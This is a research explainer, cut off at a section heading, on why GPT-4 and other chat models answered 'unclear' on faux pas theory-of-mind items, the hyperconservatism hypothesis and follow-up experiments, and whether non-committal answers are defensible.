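# Hedging and refusal in preference-trained language models and their effect on theory-of-mind scores

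## The tests, the training and the kinds of answer that lose points

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, know, want or feel, and so to explain and predict what they do. Psychologists have long measured it with short stories and questions about the characters, and researchers have recently given the same stories to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some models reply that the story does not give enough information to tell what a character knew, and the usual marking schemes count that reply as wrong. Researchers disagree about whether the mark is fair and what it shows about the model.

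One story shows the problem. Jill has just moved house, and she and her mother have bought new curtains. Jill has just hung them when her best friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. Jill asks whether Lisa likes the rest of the bedroom. The test question is "Did Lisa know the curtains were new?"

Most people answer that Lisa did not know the curtains were new. The story doesn't say so, but she remarks that she hopes her friend will replace them, so she presumably thinks they are old. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) put the story to GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model in the spring of 2023. GPT-4 replied that it was "unclear from the story whether Lisa knew the curtains were new or not", and scored zero. Yet it had no trouble recognising that such remarks hurt, and it matched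 or beat the human volunteers on every other theory-of-mind test in the study.

### What the tests ask

The false belief test is the most familiar theory-of-mind test. In the Sally-Anne version described in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out of the room, and Anne moves it under the couch. Respondents must say where Sally will look when she comes back. The correct answer is on the table, because she last saw the sandwich there. To get this right, respondents must set aside their own knowledge of where the sandwich is, but they need very little information that the story leaves out.

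The hinting test is about indirect requests. For example, someone who remarks on the heat to a friend beside a closed window probably wants the window open. Each of the test's ten everyday scenes ends in a remark like this, and the respondent explains what the speaker means and what she wants the other person to do. The answer goes beyond what the text states, but the respondent gives it as an open explanation rather than a yes or no.

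The curtains come from the faux pas test, a set of short stories in which someone gives offence without knowing it. A reader who understands such a story has to keep track of two minds at once: the speaker lacks some piece of knowledge, and the listener feels hurt. Valerie Stone and colleagues published a version for adults in 1998, and Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues published one for children in 1999. Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, trace the adult version to research on people with frontal lobe damage and the child version to research on autistic children. (The order of publication is a little misleading. Stone and Baron-Cohen (1998), in *Faux Pas Recognition Test (Adult Version)*, describe the adult stories as roughly based on the children's.)

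GPT-4 got the child version. After each story Baron-Cohen, O'Riordan and colleagues (1999), in *Faux Pas Recognition Test (Child Version)*, ask four questions:

1. Did anyone in the story say something they should not have said?
2. What was it?
3. A plain question of fact, which checks that the child followed the story. For the curtains: what had Jill just bought?
4. Did the speaker know, or remember, the fact that made the remark hurtful?

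The fourth, the belief question, checks whether the child attributes the offence to ignorance rather than malice. Its wording varies. For example, the adult version of the curtains story asks whether Lisa knew *who had bought* the curtains, which is a different piece of knowledge.

Under the original scoring rule, a child earns the point for a story only by answering all four questions correctly. Baron-Cohen and colleagues also wrote ten control stories that contain no faux pas and shuffled them among the ten that do. In one control story, Michelle has just put down a new rug, and her friend Samantha says that Michelle's new rug is just like her own. The last question asks whether Samantha knew the rug was new, and her remark shows that she did. A child who habitually answered "no" to the last question would therefore get it wrong on the control stories.

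Strachan and colleagues changed both of these things. They used the ten faux pas stories and five new ones of the same pattern, but no controls, so the right answer to the belief question was always "no". A respondent who wrote "no" without reading the stories would have got full marks, a weakness they later checked for with a new set of stories. They also based the main score on the belief question alone, giving one point for "no" and zero for anything else. They did this because several of the human volunteers had got the first question wrong out of reluctance to blame anybody, writing, for instance, that a character had said nothing wrong because he forgot. Anyone who writes that has understood the speaker's state of mind, but would have scored nothing under the all-four rule.

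The change made the whole score depend on one yes-or-no question, whose answer the reader has to infer. This scoring favors respondents who are willing to commit to an answer.

### How a base model becomes a chat model

How willing a chat model is to commit depends in part on how its developers trained it, and they do that in stages.

Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. Given the curtains story and the belief question, the base model continues the text, possibly with an answer, another question or the start of a second story. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a researcher with access to those probabilities can compare how likely "No" and "Yes" are. Any tendency to give a definite answer at this stage comes from the training text, in which worksheets and answer keys mostly give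 definite answers.

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after training it to predict the next token. It usually begins with instruction tuning, in which they train the model on requests paired with good answers so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. If many of these examples ask a question that the passage leaves open and give the answer "the text does not say", the model can learn to respond that way. This habit is useful in a system that summarises contracts, but it would also lead the model to answer "unclear" to a question about a story about curtains. Training on one-word answers to comprehension questions would make the model more likely to commit to an answer.

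The next stage, preference training, steers the model towards answers that judges prefer. Typically, the model writes two or more answers to the same request, a judge (a person or another model) picks the better one, and the developers adjust the model so that answers like the winner become more probable. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developers first train a second model to predict the judges' choices and then use its predictions as the reward. A judge might have to choose between "No, she didn't" and a paragraph explaining that the story leaves the matter open. If judges favour the careful-looking paragraph, even slightly, thousands of such choices can train the model to avoid definite answers. If they prefer confidence, the model ends up committing too easily. The judge sees only the answer, not the inference behind it, so this step could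 change what a model writes while leaving what it can work out more or less intact.

Safety training is the part of post-training that aims to prevent harmful or unfounded answers. Developers can do it with the methods just described, using different examples and judgements. Part of it teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. Another part tries to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to state invented things as fact, and Strachan and colleagues suggest that this part may explain GPT-4's caution. They point out that passing the faux pas test requires committing to an explanation without full evidence. No sentence in the story states what Lisa knew, so a model that has learned to avoid claims the text doesn't support may not commit to an answer. Chatbots also have good reason not to guess at real people's private thoughts, and training them not to could conceivably make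 them cautious about fictional characters too.

Each of these training stages could make a model more cautious, but each could also make it bolder. Only experiments that compare models before and after a given stage can show which happened. Outside researchers were poorly placed to run such experiments on GPT-4, because it was a closed system that OpenAI kept changing.

### Hedged answers, non-committal answers and refusals

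Several kinds of answer count as cautious, and they score differently under right-or-wrong marking. A hedged answer picks a side but weakens it with a word such as "probably", a non-committal answer picks no side, and a refusal declines to address the question. The examples below show how each might look for Lisa and the curtains, with two committed answers for comparison.

| Kind of answer | Example | Mark when only "no" is right |
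|---|---|---|
| Committed, correct | "No, she didn't know." | 1 |
| Hedged | "She probably didn't know." | 1 or 0, depending on the marker |
| Non-committal | "It is unclear from the story." | 0 |
| Refusal | "I can't speculate about what Lisa knew." | 0 |
| Committed, wrong | "Yes, she knew." | 0 |

A hedged answer such as "probably not" is hard to score when the right answer is "no". In conversation people would take it as a kind of no, but a rule that gives a point for "no" and nothing for anything else leaves the marker to decide whether it qualifies. Holl-Etten and colleagues understood the scheme used on GPT-4 to count any expression of uncertainty as an error. In their own study they tallied words like "maybe" separately, so a hedged answer could still be correct.

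Any scheme of this kind scores non-committal answers and refusals as incorrect, the same as "Yes, she knew". But a respondent who thinks Lisa was being deliberately nasty has made a very different mistake from one who hedges or refuses, if hedging and refusing are mistakes at all. Long replies make the categories harder to separate. GPT-4 sometimes mentioned that the speaker might not have known, but only as one possibility among several. By the definitions above, that is a non-committal answer, even though it contains the correct answer.

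This strict scoring was designed for people. The adult faux pas test also asks why the speaker made the remark, and Stone and Baron-Cohen note that some patients just say "I don't know", which scores zero. The rule is easy to defend for patients, because failing to see why someone would say such a thing may be the difficulty the test is meant to detect. With a language model, it is harder to be sure that the answer reflects this difficulty, because the developers may have trained the model to say "I don't know".

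### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists describe cases like this using the distinction between competence and performance, which Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics. Competence is the underlying knowledge that enables a system to do something, and performance is what the system does under the conditions of a given test. For example, a tired native speaker who says "I swimmed" has made an error of performance but still knows how English verbs work.

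*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argued that comparisons between humans and machines had mostly ignored the distinction between performance and competence, and so had been too quick to read odd machine errors as proof of missing knowledge. Developmental psychologists learned to be more careful. Babies drop their favourite toys and so seem not to understand gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore tested infants without requiring them to use their hands. They showed them puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, and the infants stared longer at the floating one, which showed that they already knew unsupported objects should fall.

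The same method can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but that might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so the difference from humans remained even when he did not need to speak. Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" when the experimenter removes whatever might stop a creature or a machine from showing what it knows and then tests it again.

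Firestone wrote mainly about systems that classify images, but later papers, including *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), apply the distinction to language models. Hu and colleagues apply it to theory of mind. A model can answer correctly without reasoning about beliefs, as a program that always says "no" to the belief question would whenever "no" is the right answer. A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to theory of mind, as when it misjudges what someone believes about the contents of a see-through bag only because it does not know what "transparent" means.

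The example of the babies makes it seem more obvious than it is that GPT-4's "unclear" belongs in that second group. A baby's weak hands are plainly not part of its understanding of gravity, so nobody objects to an experiment that doesn't depend on them. A settled habit of not committing to conclusions about other people is harder to separate from the ability being tested. The habit might affect only how the model answers and leave the ability intact, or it might be a defect in the ability itself, since theory of mind includes using what one has worked out.

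The zero for the curtains story can be read in three ways. GPT-4 may have worked out that Lisa did not know, but something in its training kept it from saying so. Or its caution may have been justified, because the story never states what Lisa knew, in which case "unclear" is a fair reply and the answer key is wrong. Or the failure may have been real, since people treat a tactless remark as evidence about the speaker's mind and act on it, and a system that stops at "unclear" has either not drawn that inference or cannot use it.

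## The view that GPT-4 inferred the speaker's ignorance but would not commit to it

Strachan and colleagues argued that GPT-4 scored zero on the curtains story because, although it could tell that Lisa probably didn't know, it was too cautious to say so. They ran two follow-up experiments to test this explanation. Their study is still the strongest case for this view, but they collected all their data in 2023, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

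### Five tests and one odd result

The study compared people with three chat models: GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5, and LLaMA2-70B-Chat, a Meta model that anyone can download and run. The researchers added LLaMA2 after a reviewer pointed out that nobody could properly replicate results from a closed model that kept changing.

Each model took five tests: false belief, hinting, faux pas, irony and "strange stories". In the irony test, respondents say whether a speaker believed what they had just said. In the strange stories, they explain why a character says something that isn't literally true, such as a lie or a bluff. Each model took every test 15 times, each time in a new chat with no memory of earlier ones, so the researchers could treat each chat as a new participant. About 50 people took each test online, for a total of 250, and typed their answers in their own words. The follow-up experiments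 brought the number of people to 1,907.

Most of the published stories had been available for years, and the models had probably been trained on them. The researchers therefore wrote new stories on the same pattern for every test that was already public. GPT-4 did about as well on the new faux pas stories as on the old ones, so memory of the originals doesn't explain its score.

The table shows how each model did relative to the human volunteers.

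| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Level, near perfect | Level, near perfect | Level, near perfect |
| Irony | Above | Below | Below |
| Hinting | Above | No clear difference | Below |
| Strange stories | Above | No clear difference | Below |
| Faux pas | Below | Far below, near zero | Above |

Holl-Etten and colleagues put GPT-4's faux pas score in this study at about 60%, compared with about 90% for people. GPT-3.5 failed almost completely on every story but one. LLaMA2 was the weakest of the three on irony, hinting and the strange stories, but it got full marks on faux pas in every chat except one.

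Something about the faux pas test itself was probably affecting the scores. Oddly, the model that was worst at reading people overall did best on this test, while GPT-4, which could explain a double bluff, seemed unable to work out that Lisa hadn't heard about the curtains. The wrong answers gave a clue to the cause.

On the belief question, which alone decided the score, the researchers marked 349 of the GPT models' answers wrong. The models answered that the speaker knew in only two of those cases. Nearly all the other answers were non-committal, saying in effect that the story didn't give enough information. People almost never answered that way, as the researchers told their reviewers in correspondence that Nature Human Behaviour published as *Peer Review Information*.

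This pattern counts against the simplest kind of misunderstanding. A model that interpreted Lisa's remark as deliberately rude, or one that was guessing, should have answered "yes, she knew" fairly often. But a model that had inferred nothing about what Lisa knew might also answer that the story is unclear, so the wrong answers alone couldn't show whether GPT-4 had inferred her ignorance.

### Three explanations and a reworded question

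Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. According to the *failure of inference* hypothesis, GPT-4 never worked out what the speaker knew, which would have required knowledge from outside the story. For example, the story does not state that it is rude to call a friend's new curtains horrible, and without that premise Lisa's remark reveals little about what she knew.

They named the next explanation after *Buridan's ass*, the donkey in a philosophical puzzle who starves because it can't choose between two equally attractive bales of hay. On this account, GPT-4 could generate the right answer but couldn't choose it over the alternatives because it didn't rank the possibilities by likelihood. The replies in which it listed the speaker's ignorance as one of several possibilities fit this account.

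Under the *hyperconservatism* hypothesis, GPT-4 worked out the possibilities and ranked the speaker's ignorance as the likeliest, but was too cautious to commit to it. The experiments did not test whether training caused this caution.

To tell these explanations apart, the researchers reworded the belief question. In one story, Richard makes a careless remark about a toy aeroplane that James gave him for his birthday. The original question was whether Richard remembered that James had given it to him. The new one, the likelihood question, was whether it was *more likely* that he remembered or that he didn't. If a model answered wrongly or wouldn't choose, the researchers then asked for the most likely explanation of the remark and gave half credit for a correct reply.

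Each hypothesis makes a different prediction:

- If GPT-4 had failed to make the inference, it shouldn't be able to produce the right answer as a plausible explanation at all, even after the follow-up.
- If it was stuck like Buridan's ass, it should list several explanations and treat them as equally plausible.
- If it was only being too cautious, it should now answer correctly, because saying that something is more likely doesn't require claiming that it is true.

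GPT-4 answered all 225 items correctly (15 stories in each of 15 chats) without needing the follow-up. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, although it needed the follow-up on about 3% of items and failed to recognise the faux pas on about 9%. The researchers ran this experiment in April and May 2023, within weeks of the original test, so a major change to the model in between is unlikely to explain the improvement.

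The result is hard to explain if GPT-4 had no preference between the two answers, because a model that picked at random would get about half of them right. And if GPT-4 had lacked the social knowledge needed to see that Richard had forgotten, the new wording wouldn't have supplied it.

Albergo, one of the researchers, endorses the hyperconservatism hypothesis in *Decoding Minds*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same study. The thesis also suggests that GPT-4 failed because it has no body and no experience of social life, and so couldn't grasp the full context of a faux pas. That lack might explain why a model would leave an uncertainty unresolved, but it can't explain a failure to understand the story, because the model that answered the likelihood question perfectly had no body either.

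However, this result does not fully establish the hyperconservatism hypothesis, which says that GPT-4 reached the conclusion when asked the *original* question but held it back. The experiment shows how GPT-4 answered a different question. The new wording may have made it acceptable to give an answer that GPT-4 had already worked out, or it may have prompted GPT-4 to compare the two possibilities for the first time.

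Strachan and colleagues describe their finding in two ways. In the results, they say an overly conservative approach prevented commitment. In the discussion, they say GPT models "do not compute these inferences spontaneously to reduce uncertainty", which suggests that the model may not have reached a conclusion under the original wording. Their recoding of the original answers fits the second description better, since scores hardly rose when they gave credit for merely mentioning that the speaker might not have known. A model that had inferred the speaker's ignorance could have left it out of every answer, but it might be expected to mention it more often.

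So the likelihood question gives good evidence that GPT-4 *could* identify the likelier state of mind when asked to, but much less about whether it had done so when it answered "unclear". This difference matters for predicting what the model will do in a conversation where nobody asks which state of mind is likelier, but not for establishing whether it had the ability.

### A model that always answers "didn't know"

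The likelihood experiment also had the same weakness as the original test. The speaker was ignorant in every story, so a model that always answered "didn't know" would have scored 100%.

A reviewer had already raised a version of this worry. The reviewer asked GPT-4 the test's first question, whether someone had said something they shouldn't have, without giving it the story and allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer. Over 15 tries, GPT-4 nearly always said yes. It also nearly always said yes when the reviewer asked, again without the story, whether it was more likely that Joe knew that Mike was in the cubicles.

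The researchers replied in Nature Human Behaviour that a habit of saying "yes" couldn't explain their results. GPT-4's errors on the original question weren't "yes" answers, and "yes" isn't a sensible answer to the likelihood question, which asks whether it is more likely that someone knew or didn't know. The reviewer had used a shortened version of this question because a misprint in a figure cut off the end. But the researchers accepted that a habit of answering "didn't know" was a real concern, because it could explain GPT-4's perfect score on the likelihood question and LLaMA2's near-perfect score on the original one.

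They therefore wrote the *belief likelihood test*, which has six new stories in three versions each. The versions of a story differ in only one remark.

In one of the stories, Michael was an awkward boy at school who spent his time alone writing poetry. He has since become confident and sociable. At his ten-year reunion he meets Amanda, who was in his English class, and over drinks she says one of three things:

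- **Faux pas:** she describes a super-awkward boy from her English class who wrote poetry, and hopes he isn't there tonight.
- **Neutral:** she asks Michael where the bar is.
- **Knowledge implied:** she asks Michael whether he still writes poetry.

The question is always whether Amanda more likely knew or didn't know that Michael was the boy from her class. She almost certainly didn't know if she makes the faux pas, and almost certainly did if she asks about his poetry. A respondent who uses the remark should therefore change their answer with it, while one with a fixed habit should give the same answer every time.

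The researchers presented each version to each model 15 times in separate chats, which gave 90 answers per model for each kind of remark. They also recruited 900 new people, each of whom read a single story. They sorted the answers into "knew", "didn't know" and "unsure", then used a chi-square test to compare the answers to the neutral version with the answers to each of the other two. The test produces a larger number the more two sets of counts differ. The results, shown in brackets below, also depend on the number of people or chats, so they don't show whether humans were more sensitive than the models.

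| Respondent | "Unsure": faux pas | "Unsure": neutral | "Unsure": knowledge implied | More "didn't know" after the faux pas than after the neutral remark? | More "knew" after the knowing remark than after the neutral one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 11 of 303 | 28 of 303 | 0 of 298 | Yes (56.2) | Yes (143) |
| GPT-4 | 6 of 90 | 42 of 90 | 17 of 90 | Yes (109) | Yes (18.1) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | Yes (8.4) | Yes (21.5) |
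| LLaMA2-70B | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | Yes (20.2) | No clear difference (1.8) |

#### LLaMA2's high score

LLaMA2 gave much the same answers whether Amanda asked about the bar or about Michael's poetry, although the poetry question strongly suggests to a human reader that she knows who he is. Its score of nearly 100% on the original test, where "didn't know" was always the right answer, therefore probably didn't depend on such clues.

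GPT-4's answers to another question suggest the same thing. All three models said after every faux pas that someone had said something they shouldn't have. But LLaMA2 also said so after every neutral and every knowing remark, including a request for directions to the bar. GPT-3.5 said so after 71% of the neutral remarks and 88% of the knowing ones. GPT-4's figures were 15% and 28%, close to the human figures of 19% and 30%.

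The format of the test may have encouraged these mistakes. The second question in every version was what the person had said that they should not have, which implies that there was an offence. GPT-4 and most people resisted that implication.

Later researchers have treated the LLaMA2 result as settled. *FriendBench* (2026), a test of how well people and models judge two people's familiarity with each other from a recorded interaction, cites it as a case where response bias, not inference, gave a model its apparent advantage. This is one reason *FriendBench* reports statistics that separate a respondent's general leaning towards one answer from its ability to tell two cases apart.

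The original evidence is a little weaker than that. LLaMA2 said "didn't know" more often after the faux pas than after the neutral remark, which a completely fixed habit wouldn't produce. The odds in favor of *no* difference between the neutral and knowing remarks were less than two to one, and the researchers wrote only that LLaMA2's superiority possibly reflected a bias. The safest conclusion is that LLaMA2's score on the original test is very little evidence of how well or badly it grasps faux pas.

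#### GPT-4's remaining caution

GPT-4 did much better on the test. Like people's answers, its answers shifted towards "didn't know" after the faux pas and towards "knew" after the knowing remark. A habit of attributing ignorance can't explain shifts in both directions, so GPT-4's perfect score on the likelihood question probably reflected the content of the stories.

But GPT-4 also gave non-committal answers about 24% of the time across the three versions, compared with about 4% for people, even though the question now asked only which possibility was *more likely*.

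Most of the difference comes from the neutral version, where 42 of GPT-4's 90 answers were unsure. It is hard to count these answers as mistakes, since the researchers designed the neutral remark to give no clue either way. If anything, it is surprising that more than 90% of people gave a definite answer.

The knowledge-implied version is more informative. None of the 298 people was unsure in that version, but GPT-4 was unsure in 17 of 90 answers. The fall in its unsure answers from 42 to 17 also explains part of its movement towards "knew", and by itself accounts for a little over half of the 18.1 in the table.

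Those 17 answers may reflect the same caution, so strong that GPT-4 sometimes wouldn't even say which of two things was likelier. But that reading makes the hyperconservatism hypothesis less appealing, because the likelihood question was supposed to remove the reason for caution, and a hypothesis that explains both the answers GPT-4 gives and the answers it withholds is difficult to test. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have failed to infer what the remark implied, or inferred it but given it too little weight. The experiment can't distinguish these failures from caution. The hyperconservatism hypothesis could therefore be right about most of GPT-4's behaviour on the original test without explaining all of these answers.

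GPT-3.5 almost never committed to an answer on the original question, but in this experiment it always did, even in the neutral version, which gave it hardly any evidence. Its answers still shifted in the right direction with the remarks. Whether it committed therefore depended heavily on the wording of the question and little on how much evidence the story contained. However, the two experiments were about six months apart, and OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime. GPT-4's unsure answers, by contrast, were concentrated where the evidence was thinnest.

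### Why GPT-4 passed the hinting test

The same reviewer raised another objection, which they called "very minor" although it challenges the central claim of the hypothesis. If GPT-4 avoids drawing conclusions from incomplete information, it should also fail the hinting test. That test leaves information out too, since the friend beside the closed window never says that she wants it open, but GPT-4 did better on it than people did.

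The researchers replied that speculating differs from committing to a conclusion. On the hinting test, respondents speculate about what a speaker means, and they can do so in open-ended text, which language models are good at producing. On the faux pas test, they must also use their speculation to commit to a conclusion. Too much caution could keep a model from committing without keeping it from speculating.

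This distinction is reasonable, and it fits the likelihood result, since asking what is "more likely" also invites speculation. But the researchers proposed it after seeing the scores, and their own irony test fits it less well. That test asked a yes-or-no question about someone's state of mind, whether the speaker believed what they had said, and GPT-4 again did better than people. If the yes-or-no format were enough to make GPT-4 cautious, it should have had trouble there too. Perhaps the irony stories made the right answer more obvious, in which case the strength of the evidence matters as well as the form of the question.

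It is also unclear how well GPT models do on hints. Holl-Etten and colleagues describe a study by Brunet-Gouet and colleagues in which GPT-4 scored only about 67% on the hinting test, compared with about 80% for neurotypical adults. GPT-3.5 did worse and usually offered several hypotheses, often including the right one, as the reviewer would have predicted of an overcautious model. These results suggest that the difference between the two tests may be less clear-cut than it looked in the data of Strachan and colleagues, who found GPT-4 close to perfect on hints.

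Researchers could test the reply by swapping the formats. They could ask an open-ended question about the faux pas story, such as why Lisa said what she said about the curtains, and a yes-or-no question about the person by the window, such as "Does she want it open?" If the distinction between speculating and committing is right, GPT-4 should then be cautious about the hints instead of the faux pas stories.

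### Results from a different prompt and from newer models

If GPT-4's problem was caution, telling it to commit should also improve its answers. Holl-Etten and colleagues did something close to this in November 2023, when they gave GPT-4 the adult faux pas test ten times in English and ten times in German. They told it to decide on a single most likely answer, be brief, and put itself in the characters' shoes. GPT-4 scored 92% in both languages, compared with 95% for neurotypical adults in an earlier study.

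They suggest that their figure may be so much higher than the earlier 60% because of the instructions, a later version of GPT-4, different questions and more lenient scoring of uncertain answers. On its face, this is good support from an independent group for the hyperconservatism hypothesis.

However, the 60% covers only the belief question, while the 92% pools six questions per story, including who made the remark and how the other person felt. If GPT-4 had answered the other five questions perfectly and still missed the belief question 40% of the time, it would have scored about 93%. The 92% is therefore compatible with either a large improvement on the belief question or none.

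Even when asked for the single most likely answer, GPT-4 used words such as "maybe" in up to 42% of its answers. Most of these answers presumably still picked a side, which is some progress over "it is unclear".

No published study appears to have repeated the original belief question with models from 2025 or 2026, so it is not known whether the pattern persists. The nearest result comes from *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well models can spell out the beliefs of characters in a story. On one of its measures, GPT-5 (73) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (79) both scored lower on faux pas stories than on the other six categories. On another measure, both scored above 90 on the same stories. Neither measure shows whether a model would answer "no" or "unclear" when asked about Lisa.

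*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports perfect or near-perfect scores for GPT-5 and Claude on two other tests in the battery, Sally-Anne and the strange stories, but it doesn't include the faux pas test. In 2023, GPT-4 was already at or above the human level on both tests while failing the faux pas belief question, so the newer models' scores don't show whether they would answer that question correctly.

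The original experiment would be easy to repeat, but it would now need new stories as well, including some in which the speaker did know. The curtains story, the right answer and an account of GPT-4's mistake have been in a widely read paper since May 2024, and newer models may well have been trained on it. A confident "no" about Lisa would therefore mean little on its own.

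## The view that "it is unclear" is a defensible answer

The hyperconservatism hypothesis assumes that "no" was the right answer and that GPT-4 should have given it, an assumption that one of the paper's reviewers doubted.

The draft that the reviewers read in 2023 used a different story as its example. Kim helps her mum make an apple pie for her uncle's visit. She carries it out of the kitchen and tells him she made it just for him. Uncle Tom replies that it looks lovely and that he loves pies, "except for apple, of course!" The belief question is whether he knew the pie was apple, and the correct answer in the key is no.

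A reviewer who specialises in GPT models defended GPT-4's non-committal answer in the peer review published by Nature Human Behaviour. The reviewer suggested that Tom might have thought the family knew he disliked apple pie, but they had forgotten. The same thing had happened to someone close to the reviewer with a banana cake, and the baker took offence but also admitted the mistake. The reviewer thought it "highly questionable" to rely on a theory-of-mind test that penalises a non-committal answer.

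This explanation makes the answer key wrong only if Tom also recognised the pie and was reminding the family that he doesn't eat apple. If he didn't recognise it and trusted them to remember his tastes, he had good reason to assume it was cherry or plum, and the answer is still "no". The story allows for him recognising it, since the pie is in front of him and he comments on how it looks. In the adult version by Stone and Baron-Cohen, the pie is still in the kitchen and the guest can only smell it, which makes his ignorance easier to believe. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), a study that stress-tests the social reasoning of language models, uses a similar pie to explain what a faux pas is. Its summary states that the guest doesn't know what the hosts have baked, whereas a child taking the test has to infer this.

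### How far people agreed

Strachan and colleagues replied to the reviewer that intuitions vary, particularly when a story resembles something that has happened to the reader. Only 78.40% of their 51 human volunteers (about 40 people) had given the expected answer about the pie, the second-lowest figure for any single item. They therefore changed the paper's example to the curtains story, where the figure was 92.16% (about 47 people). However, the pie story stayed in the test and still counted towards GPT-4's score.

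Since people almost never gave non-committal answers, most of the eleven or so volunteers who missed the pie question presumably wrote that Tom *did* know. The disagreement suggests that the story supports more than one answer, and "it is unclear" describes the spread of human opinion fairly well. But hardly anyone gave that answer, even about the pie, which counts against the view that it is defensible.

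The answer format may have kept some volunteers from expressing doubt. Strachan and colleagues paid them by the hour and accepted answers as short as two characters, so "no" was the quickest thing to write. The format can't have stopped everyone, because in the later experiment some people said they were unsure, mostly about the neutral stories.

### Two questions in the same words

"Did Lisa know the curtains were new?" can mean two different things.

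The question can be read as being about whether the story states or entails an answer, which could be called the *text reading*. If the story entailed that Lisa didn't know, no consistent way of filling in the details could have her knowing. But Lisa could have heard all about the shopping trip and be a very blunt friend, and nothing in the story would contradict that. On this reading, "unclear" is correct and a flat "no" is a mistake.

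On the *best-guess reading*, the question is about what is probably true, given the story and what the reader knows about how people behave. "Unclear" is then evasive unless the evidence is balanced, because the person asking can see that the story doesn't state the answer and wants the reader's judgment.

The GPT models' usual objection, that the story didn't give enough information, fits the text reading. Strachan and colleagues also describe some replies suggesting that the speaker might have known and was "just expressing an opinion", the kind of possibility a strict reader has to leave open.

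GPT-4's perfect score on the likelihood question also fits this explanation. Asking whether Lisa *more likely* knew or didn't know rules out the text reading, because one can judge which is likelier even if the text entails neither. A model that took the original question to be about the text would answer "unclear" to it and still get the reworded one right, without being too cautious. The experiment therefore supports this explanation about as well as it supports the hyperconservatism hypothesis.

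People read the question as asking for a best guess because of what they expect from conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume a speaker is being cooperative and has a point. If someone asks whether Dad is home and his car is in the drive, "probably" is a more helpful reply than "the car doesn't prove it", even though the latter is true. Similarly, asking about Lisa's knowledge would be strange if the only acceptable answer were that the story doesn't mention it.

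The setting also slightly favours reading the belief question as one about what the text states. In Baron-Cohen and colleagues' test, the experimenter tells children that the questions are "to see what you think" of the stories, which invites an opinion. Strachan and colleagues instead printed an introduction with their later stories that describes the questions as "about what happened in the story", and they say the introduction was the same across their tests. Their belief question also came straight after a factual question whose answer was in the text. But the human volunteers took the same test and still gave their best guess, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

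A chatbot might reasonably be held to different expectations from a person. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of how models handle unanswerable questions, counts it as good behaviour to acknowledge that a question is ambiguous, and the model may also answer it under each interpretation. A single answer without a disclaimer counts as a failure to abstain. Replying that the speaker may or may not have remembered comes close to meeting this standard, but scores zero on the faux pas test. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) similarly argues that a good assistant shows its uncertainty instead of silently picking an interpretation, and recommends training that rewards models for showing it.

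These standards don't fully apply here because they are mainly for users who have left something out of a request and can supply it when the model asks. Nobody can ask Lisa what she knew, and the reader will get no more information.

A model that answers a different question can still be wrong. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models gave probabilities for where a character believed an object was. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, spread its probabilities over the containers as if the question were where the object *could* be. This was an error because the question was about the character's belief, and GPT-5 was nearly perfect on the same task. "Did Lisa know?", by contrast, allows both readings.

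### How much the remark reveals

If the question is read as asking for a best guess, whether "unclear" is a fair answer depends on how strong the evidence is. The example below uses invented numbers to show this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

Suppose that before Lisa speaks, it is equally likely that she knows the curtains are new and that she doesn't. If she doesn't know, she may think they came with the house, and hoping that Jill will replace them is a natural thing for a friend to say. Say there is an 18% chance of her making the remark. If she does know, the remark is cruel or extraordinarily blunt, so say the chance is 2%. Then:

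P(didn't know, given the remark) = (0.18 × 0.5) / (0.18 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5) = 0.09 / 0.10 = 90%

Both chances are small, because most visitors don't criticise the curtains whether they know about them or not, but only the ratio of the two chances affects the odds. The remark is nine times as likely from someone who doesn't know, so it multiplies the odds that the speaker doesn't know by nine.

The answer also depends on the starting probability. Lisa is Jill's best friend and may well have heard about the curtains already, in which case starting from even odds favors the answer key too much.

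| Chance that Lisa knew, before the remark | Chance that she didn't know, after it |
|---|---|
| 25% | 96% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 32% |

With these figures, the remark would leave a reader evenly split on whether Lisa knew only if the reader had started out about 90% sure that she did. Someone could be that sure about a best friend, but nothing in the story requires it.

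The pie is different. Tom is looking at it, so it's more likely from the start that he knows what it is, say 75%. And a man who recognises an apple pie might well remind his family that he doesn't like apple. If the chance of the remark is 18% when he doesn't know and 6% when he does, it only triples the odds of ignorance, and the result is exactly 50%. The same reader could then say "no" about Lisa and "unclear" about Tom and be right both times. (These probabilities are not the same thing as the share of volunteers who said "no". Everyone could agree on an answer that each of them held with only modest confidence.)

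How sure a model should be before it answers "no" depends partly on scoring. But even if it is only 75% sure, "probably not" would be as honest as "unclear" and would tell the person asking more. This is the main weakness of the defence if the question is read as asking for a best guess, because GPT-4 could have expressed its doubt and still said which way the evidence pointed.

### Questions with faulty wording

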